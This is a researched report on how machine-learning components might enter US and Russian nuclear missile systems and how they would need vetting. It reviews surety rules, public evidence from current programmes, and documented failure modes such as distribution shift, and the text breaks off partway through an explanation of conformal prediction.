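# Vetting machine learning components before they enter nuclear ballistic missile systems

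## Where could machine learning sit in a nuclear ballistic missile system?

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target along a curved path. The United States keeps its nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, while Russia and China use both silos and road-mobile launchers. The American force consists of 400 Minuteman III missiles at bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Minuteman III (LGM-30G)*. Minuteman III entered service in 1970. Its planned replacement, Sentinel, includes new silos, launch centres and communications as well as a new missile, according to the Center's *Sentinel ICBM*.

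In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing rules for it. The technique is spreading through military equipment just as nuclear ballistic missiles come up for replacement. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines a nuclear weapon system to include the weapon, the means of delivering it, the support equipment, the facilities, the procedures and the people. A trained program could sit in almost any of these, so asking whether a missile "contains AI" is too coarse a question. The fullest public rules come from the US Air Force, so the American land-based system serves as the model here, though the rules don't apply to other countries.

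### From warning to target

The chain begins with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the Pentagon's term for the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a president decides on nuclear use and orders it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reports that NC3 includes about 250 separate systems by some estimates.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes four steps in attack warning. Sensors on the ground and in space detect and report an event. Analysts and computers combine the reports with intelligence. Staff then check whether the warning is valid, using automated displays and voice calls to the sensor sites. Finally, a commander judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. The system looks for two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites,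 so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. Telling real launches from other bright or moving objects is a classification task, and engineers commonly use machine learning for such tasks.

In the United States, only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Missiles from Russian territory would arrive in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts estimate the President would have less than ten minutes to decide, because detection and the mechanical steps of launching also take time. The order then goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which commands US nuclear forces, and from there to the launch crews.

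Hardened cables connect each silo to an underground launch control centre, where two officers are always on duty. A code first enables the missile. The officers then turn their keys together, which sends a "launch vote". According to Air Force Global Strike Command, one vote is not enough. At Delta One, a Cold War launch centre now run by the National Park Service, the second vote had to come from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both keys. As publicly described, this process is fixed automation in which the same codes and votes always produce the same result, and it is hard to see what a trained model would add.

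In flight, three solid-fuel motors push the missile for about three minutes. It then coasts and releases its warhead, and the whole trip takes roughly half an hour. Nobody can recall or destroy the missile on the way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The missile uses inertial navigation, in which instruments measure acceleration and rotation and a computer adds up the measurements to work out position and speed. This method needs no outside signal, but it drifts because every small measurement error goes into the running total. Any error in speed that remains when the motors stop causes a position error that grows for the rest of the flight.

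The warhead has its own steps, prearming and arming. Prearming configures the weapon so that a later action can start the sequence leading to detonation. Arming readies it so that a signal from the fuze, the device that times the detonation, will operate the firing system. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes two independent safety locks in modern warheads. One opens only to a signal that a human must enter, and the other opens only to a signal showing that the warhead has followed its expected path. The second lock depends on sensing, so it could conceivably include a learned component, though few parts of the system tolerate error less.

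A missile sits still for nearly all of its life. Technicians replace its parts, test equipment checks those parts before they are installed, and guards watch the fence. The Defense Department's site security is meant to deter, detect and delay intruders, deny them access and, if that fails, defeat them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *LGM-30 Minuteman III* lists new site security and video monitoring among recent upgrades. Software that distinguishes a deer from a person on a camera feed would be an ordinary use of machine learning, but it would still be part of a nuclear weapon system.

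### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as an image, and θ is a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts θ until the function's average error over many examples with known answers is small. Engineers choose the form of the function, the examples and the measure of error, but training sets the individual parameters, of which there may be millions.

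After training, the developers can freeze the model, so that its parameters θ never change again, or let it keep learning from data it receives in service. For a nuclear weapon, the frozen case is the one worth examining, because the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) forbids software that can modify its own instructions. The manual binds everyone who designs, evaluates or operates Air Force nuclear weapon systems. Its definition of software includes external parameters and data files that affect how the weapon operates, so a file of trained parameters would very probably count as software, though one could argue about whether parameters are instructions.

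Conventional guidance software also contains many numbers and computes an output from an input, but its behaviour comes from equations that an engineer derives from physics and writes down. A reviewer can point to a line and ask which requirement it serves. Simpler automation, such as a timer that shuts a circuit off when a signal stops, has so few possible states that someone could list them all. A frozen model allows neither check. It is repeatable, in that it will normally return the same answer to the same image, but no line in it corresponds to "ignore glare", and people can't predict its answer to a new image without running it.

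### Surety, critical signals and human intent

Nuclear surety is the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, together with control over their use. It requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never detonate in any other circumstances. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call this the "always/never" requirement and describe its two halves as opposed. Every extra safeguard makes an accident less likely but adds something else that can fail when the order is genuine.

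The "never" half comes with numbers. In normal conditions, before a weapon has received its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For a credible accident the limit is one in a million. Above these design figures stand four general standards, which the Department of Defense reissued in December 2024. They call for positive measures to prevent:

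- a nuclear yield from a weapon in an accident;
- deliberate prearming, arming, launching or release without proper authority;
- the same acts happening inadvertently;
- unauthorised access or action, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to loss or unauthorised use of a weapon.

The mention of digital means is new. The Air Force software manual still quotes the older fourth standard, which required only adequate security, and existing service rules stay in force until the services revise them. The glossary defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not happen, so a learned component does not fail the standard merely because it is imperfect.

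The Department of the Air Force makes such standards checkable for engineers by tracing critical signals, which are actions or messages that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe. These signals include authorise, prearm, launch, arm and the release of a weapon from an aircraft. Each must result from human intent, meaning the action of an authorised person, and the office in charge of the weapon must trace every component between that action and its effect. A component on this path raises a safety concern if it can interpret the signal, or if it can alter the signal so that the weapon wrongly activates or cannot return to a safe state. A converter that passes along an encrypted message it cannot read does not raise this concern.

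Unlike the other critical signals, the safing command returns a weapon to a state in which it cannot be launched or detonate. An operator can send it, and the weapon system can send it itself when the operator withdraws consent, the system detects a fault that could affect critical signals, or conditions have changed so that a detonation would violate human intent. The Air Force treats human intent as implicit in this case, so nobody has to send the command manually.

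A lost launch signal makes the weapon unreliable but generally leaves it safe, while a lost safing command is itself a safety failure. A learned component that tends to do nothing when its input is unclear would therefore be tolerable on the launch path but dangerous on the safing path, so nobody could call it "safe" without knowing where in the system it sits.

### Four uses that need different vetting

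Public debate tends to conflate AI that designs parts, AI that supports maintenance, AI that informs commanders and AI embedded in the weapon system.

The first place machine learning could sit is in design, where an engineer might use a model to shape a bracket or draft code for a missile's computer. Only the resulting object or program reaches the silo, and inspectors can measure, read and test it as if a person had made it, so vetting can concentrate on the product. The Air Force already treats ordinary tools in roughly this way. It does not require certification for compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, though it wants mature ones from reputable vendors. To guard against sabotage, it also wants developers to buy them without the seller being able to tell that they will be used for a nuclear weapon. Products designed with a model need closer inspection,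 because inspectors catch the mistakes they think to look for and a model can produce plausible code much faster than anyone can read it, but the finished part is still not a learned component.

In maintenance, a model might forecast which pump or gyroscope will fail next. Its owners can check the forecasts against what later broke, and an error usually means a wasted trip or a missed fault. A model is harder to classify if it is inside the equipment that tests whether components can properly process critical signals before technicians install them. Air Force certification covers this equipment, and if the model passes a bad part, that part goes into the weapon. Such a model belongs with the embedded ones, even though its users would call their work maintenance.

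AI that informs commanders affects the weapon only through somebody's judgement. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. The outcome depends on what a tired officer, or a president with ten minutes to decide, does with the model's output, so tests have to cover people and software together. Examples are also scarce, because no one has data from a real nuclear attack on the United States and the Cold War produced only several false warnings. If a single model merged the radar and satellite data, one mistake could distort both, and they would no longer serve as independent checks on each other.

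The last category is the embedded component, which runs inside the missile, the warhead, the launch equipment or their test equipment. Its output can take effect without anyone checking it first. No one could intervene after launch, so vetting has to be finished before then and cover every condition the component might meet. The Air Force wrote its certification procedure for embedded software, assuming that engineers would write the software's rules.

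The boundary between informing and embedding can be thin. Software for planning aircraft missions needs no nuclear safety certification, on the reasoning that an operator establishes human intent by entering the target data into the weapon system. The distinction depends entirely on that data entry. An operator who copies in whatever the software proposes still satisfies the rule, but the software has in practice chosen the aim point.

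### A hypothetical case: recognising stars

The following example of the embedded case is hypothetical and corresponds to no known programme. Suppose a missile's designers want to correct the drift in its inertial navigation by looking at the stars, whose directions astronomers know very precisely.

The arrangement has four blocks. A camera photographs the sky once the missile is above the atmosphere. A frozen model identifies the stars in the image. Conventional software then compares their positions in the image with those expected from the inertial estimate and calculates a correction. The navigation computer applies the correction and passes the new position and speed to the rest of the missile. Only the second block is learned. The missile does not need a trained model, since engineers have for decades built star trackers that match the pattern of bright points against a catalogue without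 machine learning. A designer might still want one because it copes better with blurred or cluttered images.

This is close to the most favourable case for machine learning because the task is narrow, every image has a correct answer, developers can generate as many training images as they want, and the model plays no part in the decision to launch. If vetting is difficult here, it will be harder for a component that interprets an adversary's behaviour.

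Whether the star model affects a critical signal depends on which parts of the system use its output. The Air Force counts navigation validation as a critical signal. This includes the actions needed to validate the target's location before the weapon's fuzing mechanism is enabled, and the Air Force wants the analysis of critical signals to list the navigation components important to that step. If the corrected position only steers the missile and the validation check uses a separate source, a misread star field would send the missile off course, but the check could still block the detonation. If the check also uses the corrected position, the error could make the system reject a warhead that is on course, which is a failure of "always". It could also make the system accept a warhead that is off course, which would then detonate away from the target the President chose.

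## What is known about AI in the new missile programmes?

Governments keep the insides of their nuclear missiles secret, so the public evidence about AI in them is scattered and varies widely in quality. The best evidence is usually an official document, such as a contract notice, because somebody will have to act on its wording. An official's speech is weaker, since people at conferences often describe what they would like to have. A contractor's announcement is weaker still, since companies profit from calling a product AI. Remarks by outside experts rank below these, followed by inferences from a programme's schedule or design. Hardware that investigators recover and take apart could outrank all of these, but none of the American and Russian evidence below is of that kind.

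### Minuteman III

On 24 July 2026 the US Air Force published a request for information about an AI agent for the Minuteman III programme, asking companies what they could supply before it offers any contract. The programme keeps its data in about 60 disconnected systems, some of them on local hard drives, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). Staff spend many hours on questions such as when a part will need replacing, and earlier attempts at a central system failed. The Air Force wants the agent, a program that uses a trained model to carry out multi-step tasks, to build one interface to the design drawings, maintenance data and other records. The first phase would cover only controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and the Air Force might add secret data later. The notice gives the agent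 no part in launching or operating the missiles.

This is a maintenance use at a very early stage. It could still do harm, because if the agent retrieves a superseded drawing, a technician may order or fit the wrong part. The tests technicians already run on parts should catch many such mistakes, as long as nobody substitutes the agent's answer for the test.

Companies already sell related services. Air (2026), a firm formerly called Govini, announced a $31 million contract on 15 July to map the missile force's suppliers, find gaps and help with buying for Sentinel. The work is due to finish by June 2029. Some Minuteman III parts may no longer be available from their original makers. Air calls its platform "AI-native" but does not explain in the announcement which part of the work a trained model does. Virtualitics renewed a contract with Air Force Global Strike Command for software that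 plans where to store munitions (Daigle, 2025, *AI-enabled readiness contract signed by Virtualitics and U.S. Air Force*). The company claims the software does in seconds what once took weeks. Global Strike Command runs bombers as well as missiles, so the munitions may not be nuclear.

None of this work involves the missile's own computer. However, on 1 May 2026 the Air Force asked industry how a contractor could keep the Minuteman III guidance system running through 2050, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running* (2026). A learned component could in principle enter the missile during such work, but the request is not evidence of this, since life extension often just means replacing parts that have worn out or gone out of production.

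### Sentinel and its digital models

Minuteman III may have to last that long because its replacement, Sentinel, is late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the programme's problems in *ICBM Modernization* (2025). In January 2024 the Air Force reported that Sentinel's costs had grown by 37 percent, and later estimates put the total above $140 billion. The Department of Defense let the programme continue in July 2024 but withdrew its Milestone B approval, which allows a major programme to enter system development. It also told the Air Force to reconfirm every operational requirement. The department blamed an unrealistic schedule, an incomplete basic design and a weakened missile industry.

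A new Milestone B decision for Sentinel should come by the end of 2026, according to *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026). The manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, said the Air Force has since approved the start of flight tests in 2027, with Sentinel due to enter service in the early 2030s, according to Interfax's Russian news report of 2 December 2026, *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*.

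Northrop Grumman and the Air Force often discuss Sentinel's "digital" engineering, which is easy to mistake for AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Officials Tout Digital Tools, Cyber Focus for New Sentinel ICBM*, Ben Davies, head of Northrop Grumman's defence business, describes $2 billion of spending on computer models of the missile. Engineers can run millions of checks on these models, then confirm selected points with physical tests. A vacuum-chamber firing of the second-stage motor matched the model's predictions.

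The word "model" here doesn't mean what it does in machine learning. An engineering model of a rocket motor is normally a simulation built on equations from physics. Some engineers in other fields train neural networks to imitate slow simulations and get answers faster. Northrop Grumman might do this too, but neither Davies nor the Air Force general quoted beside him mentions it. Even if the company did, the network would be used for design and would stay on the engineers' computers.

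Northrop Grumman expects Sentinel to stay on duty for about 50 years and has given it an open architecture, with published or government-controlled interfaces that make parts and software easier to replace. Brigadier General William Rogers, who runs the Air Force's ICBM programmes, says that more control over standards and interfaces will let the Air Force add new capabilities faster, "especially when it comes to things like software". The Air Force could therefore add a machine learning component decades after the first missile enters its silo, but this is an inference from the design, and neither Northrop Grumman nor Rogers describes a plan to do so.

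### Aires Tide and the warhead laboratories

The clearest American example of AI in nuclear weapons work comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that designs and builds warheads. Its administrator wrote in War on the Rocks about Aires Tide, which is a test vehicle rather than a weapon and flies a weapon's path to measure the conditions along it.

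Laboratory engineers gave a commercial AI model the specifications for the vehicle and its payloads. The model produced thousands of initial designs, and simulations on a supercomputer narrowed them down. The engineers then refined the remaining designs with the model over several rounds. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements. A metal 3D printer produced the body. The model ran on classified computers with no outside connection, and an industry team needed most of a year to install it. Ordinary test vehicles cost $1 million to $2 million each, and the administrator estimates that building them in-house could cut the cost of a flight test about tenfold.

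The administrator calls the AI the vehicle's "principal designer". The description of the process partly supports this, since the model proposed the options, but people set the requirements and made the selection. Reports that "AI designed a nuclear test vehicle" are correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that AI is inside the vehicle, because the model does not fly with it.

The same confusion can arise over warheads. David Beck, then the nominee to run the NNSA's defence programmes, told the Senate in October 2025 that the agency was using AI to help maintain and modernise every warhead in the stockpile. The Washington Times (2025) reported his answers in a summary written with AI assistance, which used the phrase "AI-enhanced nuclear weapons program". Beck listed discovering materials, optimising designs, improving manufacturing and analysing experimental data, all of which happen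 in laboratories and factories. A warhead from such a programme may contain no trained model, and Beck did not claim that any would.

### Command and control

American officials speak most openly about AI in NC3. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) describes a conference that year where several of them discussed what they wanted. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when communications equipment would need maintenance and to spot trends in cyberattacks. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said the president would always make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. In late 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who then led Strategic Command, had said that a president who asks how to carry out an option should get an answer in minutes instead of hours. Cotton wanted AI for planning, intelligence and keeping track of the command's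 own forces.

Major General Ty Neuman of Global Strike Command went further and imagined AI choosing the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces that would carry out a strike. This doesn't fit neatly among the four uses, because the model would route the message itself rather than advise a commander, but it would run in the communications network rather than in the missile or the launch equipment. If the model could not read or alter the encrypted order, it could hardly forge one. It could still delay the order or send it down a broken link, which would violate the "always" requirement.

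Neuman also wanted a person in the loop to make sure that the data was right. But the argument for using AI was that a human operator could not tell which paths were safe, so it is unclear how the same operator could check the model's choice. Neuman's statement describes what one senior planner wanted in 2025 for a future network, and is not evidence that the Air Force has built such a router.

Later statements are broader. In *STRATCOM*, Salem reports that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of the present modernisation, alongside new missiles, submarines and bombers. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll says that the first nation to harness AI responsibly across sensing, planning, logistics and command will gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". This shows that he gives AI high priority, but he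 doesn't identify a system. On missile warning, Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing American equipment as semi-automated and says AI could improve how its data is processed. That is consistent with missile warning being an area where AI may be introduced next, though an outside analyst might not know about classified upgrades.

### Russia

Russia's most quoted statement on AI in these programmes is a Kremlin factsheet on the state armaments programme, the ten-year plan for buying weapons. According to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025), the Kremlin plans wide use of innovative technologies, including AI, in the programme for 2027 to 2036. The next sentence lists the "top priority areas", starting with strategic nuclear forces. Readers who combine the two sentences will conclude that Russia plans to put AI into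 its nuclear missiles, but neither sentence states this.

The list probably just shows where the money will go. Defence Minister Andrey Belousov had given the same seven items in the same order nine days earlier: nuclear forces, space, air defence, communications, electronic warfare and control, unmanned systems and weapons based on new technologies. In TASS's *Parameters of state armament program for 2027-2036 finalized*, he calls them high-priority systems that take almost half of the programme's spending, and does not mention AI. The Kremlin seems to have placed the list after a general sentence about technology.

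Other passages support this reading. A second news report, TASS's *Russia to increase number of high-tech defense industry enterprises*, mentions AI in one sentence and the priority areas in the next. A passage in TASS's *Russia plans to upgrade nuclear triad through 2036* (2025) discusses maintaining and modernising the nuclear triad of land, sea and air forces, again without mentioning AI. TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025) reports that when Belousov discussed AI at the December meeting, the stated purpose was better operations and better decisions by commanders at all levels.

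All of this is based on English versions published by the state news agency TASS, and the Russian original may link the sentences more closely. Even if it does, the text would not show which of the four uses the Kremlin meant, because "strategic nuclear forces" have depots, planners and communications as well as missiles.

A more specific claim concerns Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered missile with a nuclear warhead. Valery Polovinkin said in a January 2026 newspaper interview that its control systems use AI to process terrain maps and the starry sky, according to TASS's *Burevestnik cruise missile processes large stock of data with AI* (2026). If this is accurate, it is an embedded use close to the hypothetical star camera in the previous section.

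There are several reasons to be cautious about Polovinkin's remark. He is the scientific head of the Krylov State Research Center, a shipbuilding institute, and TASS presents the remark as an expert's opinion, not as a statement by the missile's designers. "Artificial intelligence" is also a loose term. Star matching and terrain matching, which compares measured terrain with stored maps, are both much older than modern machine learning, and a speaker who wants to praise a missile might call either one AI. The purpose does make sense, because an uncorrected inertial system would drift a long way over a flight as long as Burevestnik's. In the test that Russia's chief of staff reported in October 2025, the missile flew for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres.

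Burevestnik is also a cruise missile. It flies through the atmosphere under power and can steer all the way to its target, so it can keep comparing the ground below with a map. Terrain maps are of little use to an ICBM coasting through space. Evidence about one is therefore a poor guide to the other, although star sightings could help both navigate.

Russia's new ballistic missile is Sarmat, a heavy ICBM. After a successful test on 12 May 2026, Russia planned to deploy the first regiment by the end of the year, according to Liang's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (2026). President Vladimir Putin had promised in 2023 that Sarmat would soon enter service, but tests failed in 2024. In the remarks quoted in Meduza's *Russia says Sarmat missile system successfully tested* (2026), Putin boasts of the missile's explosive power and gives a deployment date but does not mention AI.

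Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, has written that AI is "used or planned for use" in logistics, in missile warning and in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Logistics is a maintenance use, and missile warning would inform commanders. Because the phrase covers both working equipment and plans, it isn't evidence that any particular system exists. Most of the visible Russian effort is outside these areas. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes unmanned systems and AI as the two priorities that run through Russian policy, with autonomy advancing mainly in weapons near the front line.

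### The other nuclear-armed states

The American and Russian evidence does not show whether the other nuclear-armed states (China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, France, Britain and Israel) use AI in their missiles. The lack of examples from them here is not a finding that they have none. China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not describe any missile components.

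### How quickly is AI arriving?

Observers disagree about how quickly AI is entering the US nuclear arsenal. In June 2026 the journalist Daniel Boguslaw argued in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic, that the AI behind recent American strikes on Iran was now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Boguslaw drew on government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. Boguslaw worries most about "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes to try to stop an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground. AI could help predict a launch and find the launchers. Boguslaw fears that this would make a pre-emptive attack more tempting, and that public debate has missed the danger by focusing on keeping a human in the loop.

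Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave a different answer the same month. They wrote that nuclear integration is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work (Scharre and Depp, 2026). They do not think nuclear work has stopped, and they cite cybersecurity for NC3 as an example of progress.

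The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both describe the American military using AI for intelligence in Iran, and they disagree largely about what counts as nuclear. A system that searches for an enemy's mobile launchers can raise the risk of nuclear war even if it isn't connected to a nuclear weapon. It would also probably fall outside the certification of nuclear weapon software, because it isn't part of a nuclear weapon system. Boguslaw has the stronger argument about how AI affects the chance of war.

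For AI within the nuclear forces themselves, the evidence favours Scharre and Depp. The Air Force still keeps missile data on local hard drives and is asking industry for a way to search it, which would be odd if it were rapidly putting AI into its missiles. That isn't decisive, because the office that keeps the maintenance records does not design guidance computers. The warhead laboratories are also moving faster than the missile force, as Aires Tide shows, and design work can move quickly because engineers can discard a bad proposal.

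### Embedded use in ballistic missiles

| Evidence | Grade | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III data agent | Official document | Maintenance |
| Supply and storage software | Contractors' announcements | Maintenance |
| Sentinel's digital engineering | Official and contractor statements | No machine learning described |
| Sentinel's open architecture | Inference | Possible later embedding |
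| Aires Tide and warhead work | Official statements | Design |
| AI in NC3 | Official statements, mostly about plans | Informing commanders, maintenance and message routing |
| Russian armaments programme | Official document, through the state news agency | Not specified |
| AI in Russian logistics and warning | Outside expert's remark | Maintenance and informing commanders |
| Burevestnik | Outside expert's remark | Embedded, in a cruise missile |

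Nothing in the American or Russian evidence shows a machine learning component inside a nuclear ballistic missile, its warhead, its launch equipment or their test equipment. The only claim that such a component has been embedded is about a cruise missile, and it comes from someone who may not have worked on that missile.

How much this silence should reassure anyone depends on whether an embedded model would have become public. Suppose that someone starts with a 10 percent belief that a country has such a component, and thinks that the country would keep it secret nine times out of ten. Seeing no public evidence should then lower the belief only to about 9 percent:

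(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.09.

If the chance of secrecy were only one in two, the belief would fall to about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the silence is weak evidence in a field where secrecy is normal. It is probably slightly stronger evidence in the American case, because the Air Force publishes notices and its generals testify to Congress. But the American public record still has large gaps. For example, the GAO removed details of plans and capabilities from its public report on the missile transition because the Department of Defense considered them sensitive or classified.

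The timing of the programmes is better documented than their contents. Sarmat has already flown, so its designers have presumably settled most of what is inside it. Sentinel has not flown, and its basic design was still incomplete when the Department of Defense reviewed it in 2024. The Air Force is only now asking how to keep Minuteman III's guidance running to 2050. It could therefore still decide how to vet any learned component proposed for either American missile before anyone builds it in.

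## How do learned components fail?

Conventional components also fail, and two well-documented cases give a baseline for judging learned ones. The first happened in the American missile warning system, and the second in a rocket that used inertial navigation, as a ballistic missile does.

### A faulty chip and a reused program

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bomber and land-based missile forces, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and aircraft crews soon started their engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), blamed a chip in the equipment that prepared warning messages for transmission. The chip cost 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The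 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that ran the warning computers, constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Staff realised within minutes that the data was wrong because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack. NORAD then changed its software to recognise the fault, but the new software did not immediately catch it when it recurred on 6 June, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

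An inspector could not have guaranteed that a chip would never fail, but could have asked why a line test looked like an attack warning and why no program compared the outgoing message with its source data. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concludes that the failures were preventable and attributes them to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD added those checks, changed the test message and installed a display of what it was sending.

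Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The software in its inertial unit was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One function, which aligned the instruments before launch, kept running after lift-off. This had helped Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5. A value related to horizontal motion became too large for the program to convert to another number format, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and shut down too.

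The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how this fault reached flight. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three were safe, but there is no evidence that they checked this against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. A ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault. The board concluded that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

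A learned component can fail as Ariane's software did, under conditions its designers never justified it for. But it contains nothing a reviewer could point to, as one could have pointed to the unprotected conversion or the field full of zeros.

### Conditions that differ from training

Training makes a model's average error small on the training examples, which come from a distribution P. In service, the inputs come from a distribution Q. If Q differs from P, which is called distribution shift, a small error on P does not guarantee a small error on Q.

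The recent experiments on how learned components fail come from civil spacecraft and ground-based navigation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. That is reasonable for the failure mechanisms, because they come from the training methods, but the error rates below are specific to the models and cameras tested.

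In *SIGNN++* (2026), Sohn, Lee and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the hypothetical star camera. They took 67 photographs of the night sky with a phone, many of them cloudy or blurred, and counted an image as solved if a program identified at least three stars. SIGNN, an earlier neural network trained on simulated star fields, solved 59.7 percent. Tetra, a conventional program that matches the angles between stars against a catalogue, solved 79.1 percent. In simulated skies, SIGNN's rate fell from 84 percent under bright suburban light to 20 percent under inner-city light. Tetra's fell almost as much, from 80 to 21 percent, so conventional programs can also do worse when conditions change.

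The team then built SIGNN++ and trained it on data that imitates real skies more closely. In that data, faint stars vanish more often than bright ones, and several kinds of disturbance occur in the same image. SIGNN++ solved 98.5 percent of the photographs. It also encodes the angles between stars differently and checks its answers against the catalogue, so the training data isn't the only reason for the improvement. The developers also had to know which disturbances to expect before they could simulate them. A missile's camera would take its pictures above the clouds and the city lights, so its designers would need a different list of disturbances. They would have few chances to find out what belonged on it.

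The sky is also changing. *Detecting streaks in smart telescopes images with Deep Learning* (2025) reports streaks in about 0.16 percent of telescope data, possibly from sources such as satellites, meteors and debris, and predicts that the share will rise as more satellites are launched. After decades in a silo, a model trained today could have to process images with more streaks than its training data contained.

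Developers are getting better at closing the gap between simulated and real images. In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) trained a large vision model on about 48,000 computer-generated pictures of a satellite and tested it on 9,531 laboratory photographs of a replica. The average error in the satellite's orientation was 1.17 degrees in soft light and 1.56 degrees in harsh light, compared with previous bests of 1.75 and 2.66 degrees. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers gave the model the satellite's location in each photograph.

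Even so, the best version was wrong by more than 30 degrees on 0.10 percent of the soft-light images and 0.21 percent of the harsh-light ones, or about 13 photographs in total. For a weapon, these 13 large errors matter more than the average error. Smaller models in the study failed on photographs that were almost black or flooded with glare, and glare could also affect a star camera.

### Events that nobody has recorded

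In the 18 months to June 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have been a threat, according to Hart and Goldwater. They called in more senior officers four times, and never held a missile attack conference, the last step, which brings in the President.

A warning model trained on the historical record would have thousands of harmless events to learn from and no attacks. It could score 100 percent on that record by always answering "no attack." Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and the model would then learn their guesses about how an enemy would behave.

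Training images are much easier to get for star recognition. Sohn and colleagues used a star catalogue to generate 14,000 labelled images for each training pass. Networks that estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation usually need tens of thousands of computer-generated images, but *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) reports training accurate ones from 25 to 400 realistic images by generating new viewpoints and lighting from them.

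The missile's designers would lack pictures taken by the actual camera in flight. Flight tests are expensive, and no country flies its missiles over every route it might use in a war. Relying too heavily on the few available flights is also risky. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that developers who keep tuning a model to a narrow set of test conditions can make it perform worse in other conditions, even ones in its original training data.

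### Confident wrong answers

Many models give a confidence score with each answer. The same parameters produce both, so a change in conditions that makes the answer wrong can also make the score unreliable.

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, measured this for a network that locates 11 fixed points on a satellite. They used conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's answer into a range that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. For each labelled image in a calibration set, the method computes

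s = max p_k × ‖y_k − q_k‖,

where q_k is the network's estimate of point k, y_k is the true position and p_k is the network's confidence. The score is high when the network is confident and wrong. For a 90 percent guarantee, the method finds the threshold τ that about 90 percent of the calibration scores stay below. On a new image it draws a circle of radius τ/p_k around each estimated point. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, all 11 true points will lie inside their circles at least 90 percent of the time.

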